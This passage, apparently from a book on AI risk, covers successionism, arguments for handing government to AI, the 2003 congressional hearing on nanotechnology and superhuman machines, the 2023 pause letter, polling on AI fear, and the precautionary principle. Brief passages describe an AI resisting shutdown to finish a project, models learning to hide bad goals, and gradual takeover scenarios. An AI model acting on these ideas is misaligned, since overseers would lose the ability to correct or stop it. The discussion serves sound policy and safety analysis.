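Another objection to replacing humanity is that people have not consented to it. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, claims that practically none of the 8.3 billion people alive want superintelligence or digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no survey to support this, but successionists have no evidence of general agreement either. Even if the successors were better than us, that would not make it permissible to kill the people now alive,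 just as a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others. Successionists can avoid this objection by imagining a gentle succession in which people freely choose to have fewer children until no humans are left. But almost everyone would have to make the same choice, and a single community that kept having children could prevent it.

Ana matters little to a successionist, because she is at best a slow route to a better mind. In the machine-run country, a successionist would worry more about the machines and ask why they were using their abilities to look after people.

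### Musk's bootloader and Torres's objection

A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and is then no longer needed. According to *Superinteligencias futuras* (Alvy, 2015), Elon Musk said in 2014 that he hoped humans were not just the biological bootloader for digital superintelligence, but that this was unfortunately looking more probable. On 5 October 2026, Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

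The psychologist Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI said Musk had claimed that people were building a successor species and had suggested that AI models have moral standing. To Teslo, Musk seems to have accepted humanity's disappearance. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gave a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning while keeping his concerns about safety.

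Musk's post doesn't show whether his "success condition" includes human survival. Superintelligence could travel to the stars while people stayed on Earth, so the condition doesn't require anyone to die. But he called the outcome a success without mentioning human survival, after years of treating the same image as a warning.

Torres (2026) argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the term directs attention to the wrong people. Successionists want machines to displace humans. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but want to become posthuman themselves, by merging with machines or uploading their minds. Torres thinks unmodified people would disappear in either case, because posthumans would find them useless and want their resources. Torres therefore counts both groups as "pro-extinctionist".

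An earlier essay, *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025), gives the example of the investor Peter Thiel. When an interviewer asked him whether the human race should survive, Thiel hesitated, said yes, and then explained that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Someone who wants the human race to survive may therefore mean humans in their present form or only their descendants.

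Torres is right that the label can hide this, but "pro-extinctionist" is also misleading when applied to someone who wants enhanced and unenhanced people to live side by side. That person may be mistaken about what would happen, but does not want anyone to go extinct. Ana is a transhumanist's ideal, and her choices need not eliminate anyone. Torres's argument is about what would happen if people like her became powerful enough to stop tolerating everyone else, which also worried Agar.

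### Handing decisions to machines

Few people openly hope for human extinction, but more defend rule by benevolent machines. On 25 November 2026, Madison Mills of Axios reported a dispute over such rule in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), Axios reported that some people at Anthropic believe sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decision-making. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society and Sam Altman against a loss of "agency and control".

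Dario Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's follow-up, he distinguished governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thought more freedom for AI was often clearly desirable and would save many lives. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the topic.

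The distinction is clear for a cancer drug, because regulators can refuse to approve it, but less clear for a system that drafts the budget, assigns hospital beds and advises the courts. Each of these is a task, but together they make up much of what a government does. A better dividing line may be whether people can still reject the result and replace the system.

The writer Scott Alexander has openly defended a handover. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people could satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned, he would prefer to let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Such an AI would know more than any parliament and would want what is good for people, so its decisions should turn out better than human ones. It could even leave people alone where they were happier making their own mistakes. Alexander also thinks permanently banning smarter-than-human AI would be a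 terrible loss, which he described as "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

Even if the alignment were certain, some philosophers would still object. Philip Pettit, who defends the republican idea of freedom, argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree, because the slave lives well only as long as the master allows it. By that argument, the people of the machine-run country are also unfree, however well the machines treat them.

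Voters can together remove a government that treats them badly, even though one voter among fifty million has almost no influence. The machine-run country has taken that power from all of them, including children who never agreed to the handover. A defender of the handover who argues that no individual would lose much leaves out this shared loss.

A country that kept the power to dismiss its machines could dismiss them for bad reasons, and some people would then die of diseases or in wars that the machines would have prevented. Anyone who objects to the machine-run country has to accept those deaths. Its defenders have to explain why a population that is never allowed to change its mind is still better off.

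## How did lawmakers first argue about machines smarter than people?

The question reached American lawmakers through nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. In April 2000, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the future doesn't need us* in *Wired* magazine. Three years later, a House of Representatives committee held a hearing partly because of the article, and by the end of 2003 a federal law mentioned machines that exceed human abilities.

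### Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

Joy began to worry in 1998, when he heard Ray Kurzweil argue in a hotel bar that people would become robots or merge with them. He came to think that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in two ways. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and secret information, but knowledge alone might be enough to misuse the new technologies. Their products could also copy themselves, so one engineered microbe or robot could become many.

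Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which seemed enough for an intelligent robot. He thought it would then be only a small step to a robot species that could make evolved copies of itself.

Joy was also troubled by a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. In it, machines never rebel, but people let them make more and more decisions because the results are better, until turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy called Kaczynski criminally insane but felt obliged to confront his reasoning, which closely resembles the later argument about gradual disempowerment.

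Joy proposed "relinquishment", which meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries, followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. He accepted that checking compliance would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, reduce people's privacy somewhat, and require scientists to report wrongdoing even if they suffered for it.

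The precedent is less encouraging than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a huge bioweapons programme, and the treaty still has no inspection system. The treaty also required governments to give up weapons, while Joy wanted companies to give up products that might make them rich. He acknowledged that the new technologies didn't divide clearly into military and commercial uses.

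Joy had considered building defences instead, such as tiny machines that would hunt down dangerous ones, but he feared that they might attack living things too. Kurzweil replied that people are better off with an immune system even though it sometimes attacks the body. In his published rebuttal, *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. The same year, a member of the House announced plans for a bill to create a national commission on "engineered intelligence", according to the Congressional Record.

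### The hearing of 9 April 2003

While considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research, the House Science Committee called four witnesses to discuss the technology's effects on society. The staff briefing mentioned Joy's article and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, in which tiny robots threaten humanity. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003), the hearing transcript, records one of the first long discussions in Congress of whether machines might overtake people.

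Kurzweil spoke first. He predicted that nanotechnology in the 2020s would make almost any product for pennies a pound and keep people's bodies and brains healthy indefinitely. But he shared many of Joy's fears. He warned that machines might copy themselves without limit, or that someone might put trillions of undetectable devices into a water supply to spy on people and even control their thoughts.

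Ray Kurzweil opposed a broad ban partly because technology could still relieve so much suffering, and partly because he thought a country that gave it up would be committing economic suicide. Nanotechnology was also advancing through hundreds of separate projects, and he argued in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) that stopping them all would take a totalitarian state. A ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have the expertise and nobody would be developing defences.

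Kurzweil supported relinquishment "at the right level". For example, researchers could agree not to build machines able to reproduce in the natural environment. They could also forbid any machine from carrying its own copying instructions, so that it would have to request them from a secure central computer each time it reproduced. He admitted that a determined opponent could get around each protection, and that defenders would have to keep improving them.

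His main evidence that they could was the history of computer viruses. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but an almost unregulated industry had kept them from becoming more than a nuisance. Langdon Winner, a political scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, objected that viruses stay inside computers, while the products of nanotechnology would enter human bodies and the natural world.

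The comparison is even weaker for superintelligence. A computer virus in 2003 did only what it was programmed to do, so defeating it shows little about how to defend against a machine that could study the defences and invent a way past them. Kurzweil's examples of limited relinquishment also concerned self-replicating machines, and he proposed no similar rule for intelligent ones.

Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology nonprofit, argued that delay could make the world less safe. Law-abiding countries that waited would give up the lead to others. A project started in 2003 would also have to be large, and so easy to watch. As tools improved around the world, smaller groups could do the same work faster and in places that were hard to monitor. People now make a similar argument about compute overhang.

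### Public trust and the comparison with modified food

Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University, was more worried about losing public support than about tiny robots. She said a new technology could go from "wow" to "yuck" to bankrupt, as she thought genetically modified food had done. Opponents of the food had no sound data showing a threat, she argued, but the industry had produced and shared too little data to answer them. By contrast, the Human Genome Project had spent 3 to 5 percent of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions and had met little opposition. Colvin guessed that nanotechnology research spent less than 1 percent on such questions, and she asked for a share similar to the genome project's.

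Everyone who mentioned genetically modified food treated it as a warning, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong. Representative Nick Smith, a Michigan Republican, blamed "scare-mongering" and rejected the precautionary principle, which he took to forbid any technology that has not been shown to have zero risk. The usual principle is much less strict and applies only to serious possible harm. Representative Gil Gutknecht thought the companies had sold their seeds well to farmers but had failed to explain the benefits to consumers. Winner said European countries had refused the food for reasons they found "entirely sensible", and that calling them irrational would not help.

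Winner proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries. They would read documents, question researchers, hear arguments from several sides and write advice for the government. He wanted this to happen before products reached the market, because planners of nuclear power had kept its problems to themselves and lost public support when those problems came out.

Representative Dana Rohrabacher, a California Republican, feared that such panels would give a platform to the "nuts" and burden research with bureaucracy. Kurzweil shared his dislike of bureaucracy but distinguished public debate from regulation. An advisory panel can't stop a laboratory from working, though a government can also ignore its recommendations.

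### Sherman asks for a date

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, turned the discussion to machine intelligence. He called intelligence the most explosive thing in the universe because it had produced nuclear weapons. He noted that less than a decade passed between Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear explosions and the need to stop the weapons from spreading.

Sherman then asked how many years it would take for nanotechnology to produce an intelligence greater than any human's. He advised the witnesses to choose a number so large that no one could hold them to it. Kurzweil said 26 years, or 2029, and Peterson said 25 to 30. Colvin said 45 years, or 2048, and Winner said, "I hope never."

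Forecasters in 2026 were still about twenty years apart on AGI, which is an easier milestone.

Winner thought scientists were on their way to creating a successor to the human species, and that the public would be "profoundly distressed" to learn of it. He asked why taxpayers should fund a race of posthumans. Kurzweil answered that people with Parkinson's disease already had computers in their brains, so the research would enhance humanity rather than create a successor species. Neither showed which the research would do.

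Colvin doubted that anyone could usefully study something so far off. She wanted to find out first whether nanoparticles in products such as sunscreen were safe, because a health scandal could damage the whole field long before any intelligent machine appeared.

### The clause in the 2003 law

According to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House*, Sherman sponsored an amendment to the nanotechnology bill that added "nonhuman intelligence" to the subjects of research on social and ethical concerns. He also tried but failed to reserve 5 percent of nanotechnology research money for studying such concerns.

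The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to the NIH's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. AIP's *House Passes Nanotechnology Bill* (2003) reported that almost everyone supported the research itself, so the nearly three-hour floor debate centred on its possible effects on society.

The final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, requires the national research programme to consider ethical, legal, environmental and other social concerns, including the use of nanotechnology "in enhancing human intelligence and in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme must fund research on these concerns and hold regular public discussions, and the law suggests Winner's citizens' panels as one way to hold them. The law also ordered a study of whether responsible development needed standards or guidelines,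 including for AI and self-replicating machines.

Congress recognised the possibility of superhuman AI in law two decades before most politicians discussed it. But the clause only created a duty to consider that possibility and did not limit what researchers could build. The duty was also tied to nanotechnology, though Kurzweil had told the committee that computer chips already met a common definition of nanotechnology, so a broad reading might cover most modern AI. The clause was still in the law when Congress last amended it in December 2022.

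### The singularity in a congressional study

The Joint Economic Committee's *Nanotechnology* (2007) has a section on the singularity. The study came out that March under the name of Representative Jim Saxton, the committee's senior Republican. It divides nanotechnology's development into stages and places the singularity in "2020 and beyond". It attributes the idea to "some observers" and lists three assumptions behind it: that competition and demand for goods keep driving technology forward, that AI starts to make discoveries too complex for humans, and that technology can solve most of today's problems.

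The study wrongly describes the singularity as the point where the growth rate of an exponential curve becomes almost infinite. Exponential growth has no such point, because its doubling time is constant. Growth can become infinite in a finite time only if each doubling takes less time than the last, as happens when k is positive in the model of self-improvement. The study's second assumption might lead to this kind of growth.

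Its timetable was wrong too. The stage before the singularity, from 2015 to 2020, was supposed to bring devices that could roam the body and repair the DNA of damaged cells. Like the enthusiasts, those alarmed by nanotechnology had expected too much of it. Joy had thought that machines able to assemble products from molecules were quite likely within twenty years.

The study was more careful about opposition to progress, predicting that daily life would change much more slowly than science, partly because people and institutions can strongly resist change. This resistance had little to do with fear of new species. Firms had taken more than a decade to go from replacing typewriters to reorganising their supply chains around the internet, and computers did little for productivity until businesses changed how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor later made the same point about AI, using the example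 of electric motors.

### Sherman's proposal to pause and decide

Sherman returned to the subject in a December 2007 speech, which he updated in 2013 and published as *Engineered Intelligence* (2007). He told his audience that the experts at the 2003 hearing had agreed on roughly 25 years, but only Kurzweil and Peterson had given a figure close to that.

His argument was better than his summary of the evidence. He expected intelligent computers to help create more intelligent ones, and he distinguished intelligence from what he called ambition, a survival instinct combined with a desire to affect the world. He illustrated the difference with his washing machine, which didn't seem to care whether he turned it off, and his pet mouse, which did. He had therefore urged DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to design computers to be as useful as possible without becoming self-aware, or at least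 without becoming ambitious.

MIRI's later argument about obstacles suggests this is harder than it sounds, because a machine carrying out a long project might resist being switched off even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. Sherman's distinction still matters because it is unclear how often training would produce such a machine.

He expected AI to arrive differently from nuclear technology. The world saw the bomb before nuclear medicine, but he thought the benefits of computers and genetics would come gradually and long before the dangers. He considered it fortunate that people would have far more time to prepare than the six years between Einstein's letter and the bomb, but feared they would ignore the issues until the dangers arrived. He believed that with enough planning, people could have powerful computers without creating a new level of intelligence, and could then "pause and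 decide" whether to go further, though he did not explain how anyone would recognise the right moment to stop.

### 2016: fear as the larger danger

Interest in the subject grew after Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014 and Elon Musk began to warn about AI. In 2016, several influential bodies replied that the alarm itself could do more damage.

Early in the year, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" who predicted an AI apocalypse. Its president, Robert Atkinson, said that doomsday scenarios frightened politicians and the public and would probably erode support for research. In June he published *"It's Going to Kill Us!" And Other Myths About the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which treated mass unemployment and human extinction as myths and urged governments to speed up AI.

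In September, Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of seventeen experts found no reason to think AI was an imminent threat to humankind. Nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own, and the panel thought this was unlikely to change soon. The panel warned that if society approached AI mainly with "fear and suspicion", it would make mistakes that slowed AI's development or drove it underground, and that hindered work on making AI safe. In 2003, Kurzweil had made much the same argument about nanotechnology.

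The White House followed in October with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a government committee. The committee agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy, because the government would need almost the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for distant risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems while funding some longer-term research.

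This was a sensible argument if there were decades to spare. Work on today's failures can teach engineers how to prevent later ones, and officials who learn to regulate driverless cars may be better prepared for stronger systems. But the argument doesn't cover measures that are useful only against superintelligence, such as a treaty on the largest training runs, which might take years to negotiate.

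The evidence for "at least decades" was also weaker than it sounded. In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median researcher gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. That date was decades away, but by this estimate the technology was as likely to arrive before it as after.

Some of the predictions from 2016 failed. Atkinson's failed most clearly, because public warnings multiplied and investment in AI grew enormously anyway. Fear even motivated some of that investment, since Musk had helped found OpenAI in December 2015 partly because he was worried about AI. The AI100 panel also repeated a forecast that self-driving cars would be widely used by 2020, but they were not.

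The other claims are harder to judge. No government imposed the kind of broad restriction that might have driven AI research underground, so nobody has tested that warning. By 2026 AI agents could work for hours towards a goal, but a person had usually set that goal, so the panel's doubt about machines with long-term goals of their own has held up better. The White House forecast could still prove right, although there is no longer a consensus behind it.

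### The 2023 pause letter and its critics

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Musk signed it, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and, eventually, more than 30,000 other people.

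The request was much narrower than Joy's because it applied only to the largest models. Laboratories were to spend the six months writing shared safety rules that outside experts would check. The letter asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", and argued that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. Winner had made a similar complaint about nanotechnology twenty years earlier.

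The letter contained little evidence that GPT-4's successors would be dangerous. Its stronger argument was that developers were racing each other to build models they could not understand, predict or reliably control. It also did not specify what would happen if the rules weren't ready after six months. None of the leading laboratories announced a pause in response.

Matt O'Shaughnessy, a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the opposing case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023). It appeared on 14 September, about a week before a six-month pause would have ended, and challenged the belief behind the letter without mentioning the letter itself. By then, British prime minister Rishi Sunak had spoken of superintelligent AI, and President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could overtake human thinking.

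O'Shaughnessy argued that forecasts of superintelligence extrapolated too far from a recent trend. More data and computing power had produced better models, but developers might run out of good text or of investors willing to pay for ever larger training runs. Models still produced made-up facts and failed on unfamiliar problems, and many computer scientists thought reliable systems would need a different approach. He also noted that huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off.

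On policy, O'Shaughnessy argued that politicians have limited time and money, so attention to an imagined machine leaves less for real problems. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies, but they applied only to future models more powerful than any then available. When Sam Altman testified to Congress, he proposed licences that would not cover his company's existing products, and he avoided hard questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also feared that licences would shut out small companies, and that treating AI as a security matter would move decisions into closed meetings without civil rights groups or poorer countries.

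Some of his technical doubts look weaker now. He wrote that the credit for AI's scientific discoveries belonged to the scientists who had put old problems into a form AI could handle. By 2026, models had proved mathematical results that no human had found. But his argument about priorities doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, and his examples show that a company can use talk of future dangers to distract from present ones.

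That objection is weaker against the pause letter itself, which also warned about propaganda and lost jobs and asked for auditing, labels on AI-generated material, and legal liability for harm. A government could have adopted all of those measures without believing that superintelligence was near. A pause is harder to defend to people who doubt that superintelligence is coming, because they see only the drawbacks of the delay.

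## Is public fear a reason to hold back a technology?

In 2016 the AI100 panel thought public fear could harm AI research, while many campaigners now treat the same fear as a reason to stop it. The debate mixes four different claims:

- People's fear is evidence that a technology is dangerous.
- Fear does damage of its own, so governments should be wary of acting on it.
- In a democracy, people may refuse a technology that frightens them, whether or not they are right about it.
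- Ignoring fear leads to a backlash that costs the technology more than early restraint would have.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, an investor who thinks AI is harmless might still want it to slow down to avoid a backlash.

### What Americans say they fear

In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Only 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent felt both equally. The concerned share rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023. Since then, the overall share has barely changed, but the share among adults under 30 has risen from 42 to 55 percent, and the share among those aged 50 to 64 has fallen from 59 to 47 percent.

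The answers a poll offers can greatly change its result. In March, pollsters for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,397 adults whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. Fifty-five percent said more harm and 34 percent said more good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports responses to a similar question about society in general, but with a third option, equal amounts of harm and good. Fifty-two percent chose that option, 39 percent said more harm and 9 percent said more good. A newspaper could therefore truthfully report either that most Americans expect more harm than good or that most do not.

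None of these questions mentions superintelligence, and many people may be thinking of their jobs when they answer. Pew found that 71 percent expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, and Gallup found that 79 percent expect this within ten. Yet in the Quinnipiac poll, only 30 percent of workers were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete.

Fear of losing work is a poor argument for banning superintelligence. A perfectly controlled AI system could still replace an accountant, and unemployment insurance would help the accountant but do nothing to prevent extinction. Fear of job loss and fear of extinction can also move in opposite directions. YouGov (2025) found that after March 2025, more Americans became concerned about AI ending the human race while fewer expected it to cut jobs in their own industry.

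Polls about extinction vary even more. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 registered voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction. In March 2025, 37 percent of adults told YouGov they were concerned about it. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, 66 percent called human extinction a good reason not to develop "superhuman AI".

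These questions measure different things, since someone can think extinction is an excellent reason not to build a machine and also think it will never happen. In the same survey, 23 percent called extinction a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some probably thought it was too unlikely to matter, but others may have misread the question and meant that extinction would be bad.

The survey's main result was that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never developed (30 percent) or developed only after it had been shown to be safe and controllable. Before answering, people read a description of superhuman AI, including statements that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks.

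The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5 percent of Americans surveyed wanted superhuman AI developed "as quickly as possible". The institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. But his 95 percent includes people who were unsure and the roughly 11 percent of respondents who wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes.

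Some people also agree with almost anything a pollster suggests. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52 percent of AI workers supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) describes a partial remedy in which respondents rated both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and its opposite, so anyone who agreed with both scored near the middle.

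Polls by organisations that don't campaign on AI show a similar preference for caution. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent of 2,140 adults gave that answer in September, while 8 percent said AI was developing too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. These polls support the claim that most Americans want more caution, but not the claim that most want a ban.

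### Dread as evidence

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth. Only the experts' rankings roughly followed the number of people each hazard killed in a year.

Slovic's later work attributed much of the difference to two sets of qualities. People dread a hazard if they feel unable to control it, if it could kill many people at once, or if it endangers people who gain nothing from it. They also tend to worry more about hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread mattered more than this second set of qualities. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

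Superintelligence has nearly all of these qualities, so people would probably fear it whether or not it was dangerous. That makes their fear weak evidence of danger. Suppose people would be this frightened of 80 percent of dangerous technologies and 60 percent of harmless ones. If we had put the chance of danger at 10 percent, their fear should raise our estimate to only about 13 percent.

Dread is partly justified, though. A hazard that might kill everyone at once is worse than one that kills the same number of people over many centuries, because nobody would be left to recover. Average deaths per year don't reflect that difference.

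Slovic also found that people tend to think useful technologies are safe and risky ones are useless. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern across many fields before applying the same approach to AI. People may judge both safety and usefulness by how much they like a technology. First impressions formed this way are a poor guide to superintelligence, because the abilities that would let it cure diseases could also let it create them.

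People may also neglect the risk because it is unprecedented. They find it easier to worry about dangers they can remember, and no superintelligence has ever hurt anyone. Jain found that only 6 percent of voters put AI among their top two issues, and that a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but still didn't rank AI that high. Films about killer robots may make it easy for people to tell a pollster that AI could end humanity, but not to think of it as something that could really happen to their children. The public could therefore be too afraid or not afraid enough, and polls can't show which.

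### Expert concern, and Agar's case for carrying on

Experts' alarm is better evidence than the public's if harmless technologies alarm experts less often. If 80 percent of dangerous technologies would alarm experts but only 20 percent of harmless ones would, their alarm would raise an initial 10 percent chance of danger to 31 percent.

But the experts disagree. An essay in New Humanist (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave superintelligence, if achieved, a 5 percent chance of causing extinction or permanent disempowerment within a century. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sees a 10 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years unless governments regulate it strongly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought this less likely than an asteroid strike. Slovic's experts could look up how many people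 nuclear power had killed, but AI experts have no such record for superintelligence, so their estimates are only as good as the reasoning behind them. Still, a median estimate of 5 percent is reason for caution, since a 5 percent chance of collapse would be enough to keep a bridge closed.

Nicholas Agar, the critic of radical enhancement, thinks even a real risk wouldn't justify delay. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that we have good reason to expect to solve from those we don't. In 2016 no electric car could travel 600 kilometres on one charge, but engineers had good reason to expect that better batteries would solve this, whereas nobody had such grounds for expecting a live *Tyrannosaurus*. He argues that controlling a superintelligence is like the battery problem because progress in AI will itself supply the solution, so delaying AI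 would delay the solution too.

He expects this because machines will learn to act in the world gradually. The first AI agents will be clumsy, so people will notice and correct their bad goals. Suppose a system that analyses the causes of cancer decides to give people cancer. It would know a lot about tumours but not how people would react when it started recommending tobacco and sunbeds. By the time agents became skilful, engineers would have had many chances to teach them better goals, and other AI systems could help restrain any that went wrong.

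Agar also thinks Nick Bostrom confuses two claims: that nobody could stop a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone, and that someone is likely to build one. The first may be true, but the second doesn't follow from it. This is a good point, and many frightening stories about superintelligence support only the first.

His forecast has been partly right. AI agents arrived gradually, and developers correct many of their faults. But he expected programmers to fix a machine by rewriting "any offending lines of code", which would make it easier to reform than a teenager. Trained models have no such lines, and developers often can't tell whether they have removed a bad goal or only taught the model to hide it. No test of what a model would do if it could no longer be stopped is as reliable as measuring how far a car goes on one charge.

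A pause could make people safer even if it postponed the solution, because the solution needs to arrive before the dangerous machine, not by a particular year. A pause that delayed the solution by three years and the machine by five would do so. If it delayed both equally, it would achieve little, and Agar would be right to object.

Finally, Agar compares AI research to jogging, which slightly raises the risk of a heart attack that day but is worth it for most healthy people. Joggers, though, risk only their own lives, and they get the benefits. Nobody would recommend jogging if one run in twenty killed the runner, and one in twenty is the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in the 2023 survey. The comparison works only if that chance is tiny, as Agar believes.

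He relied on the precautionary principle to oppose radical enhancement, so it is odd that he rejects delay for AI. He could answer that enhancement might destroy what people value even if it works as intended, whereas AI would do so only if it went wrong.

### Jonas, precaution and Sunstein's objection

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that if people waited for proof, it could be too late to act. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he proposed a "heuristics of fear". People often discover how much they value something only when they might lose it, so imagining a loss can show them what they need to protect. People don't automatically fear disasters that would happen to those not yet born, so Jonas considered it a duty to imagine such disasters and feel an appropriate fear. This deliberate fear is very different from the unease that pollsters measure.

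He also argued that, when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to forecasts of disaster than to forecasts of success. In a passage quoted in TheCollector's article applying his ideas to AI, he wrote that evolution makes small changes and can survive most of its mistakes, while technology compresses many small steps "into a few colossal ones". He thought nobody had the right to gamble everything on the promise of a better life.

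Jonas's ideas helped inspire the precautionary principle, which has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, in the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, covers any threat of harm to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead with an activity.

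The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle gives no guidance because it forbids inaction as well as action. If a government keeps a new drug off the market until it is certain the drug is safe, some patients may die without it. The principle would then forbid both selling the drug and withholding it. In the same way, building superintelligence might kill people, but not building it might leave them to die of diseases it could have cured.

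Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losing what they have more than they like gaining something of equal value. They assume that nature is benign, remember dramatic dangers more easily than dull ones, and focus on how bad an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. They also forget that regulation can itself cause harm. Someone who worries about AI but never thinks about the diseases it might cure is making several of these mistakes.

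Supporters of restraint reply that an irreversible catastrophe is a special case, because a government can later reverse a decision to wait, but not one that kills everyone. Sunstein partly agrees. He thinks it is sensible to spend money to prevent a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he repeats that there are risks on all sides, but he also proposes a narrow "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the worst dangers, where nobody can estimate the probabilities.

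The reply depends on three assumptions. There must be enough evidence for the catastrophe to distinguish it from others people can imagine, such as a pause provoking hostile aliens. Waiting must lower the risk, for example by giving researchers time to learn something useful, rather than leave the work to less careful developers. Waiting must also not carry a comparable risk. If only superintelligence could stop an engineered plague, Sunstein's objection would apply again, because either choice could lead to catastrophe.

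The argument supports a pause, which a government can lift, more strongly than a permanent ban, which would give up whatever superintelligence could have offered.

### Technopanics and the damage fear can do

The policy analyst Adam Thierer thinks public alarm is a greater danger for governments than most new technology. In a 2013 article on "technopanics", he described intense reactions by the public, politicians and academics to new media and technologies, especially ones that young people use. He blamed them on nostalgia, on older people's unfamiliarity with new things, and on journalists, campaigners and companies that gain from bad news. He argued that these groups exaggerate the threat and that governments respond with rules that prevent useful experiments. Thierer prefers to let people try new things, adapt to them, and deal with harms as they appear.

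This is sensible for video games, because a society can discover its mistake and change course, but it works badly for a harm that would leave nobody alive to adapt. Past panics are also a biased sample, since people call something a panic only after the danger turns out to be small. Sunstein mentions a collection of cases, including asbestos, in which governments responded too slowly to real risks.

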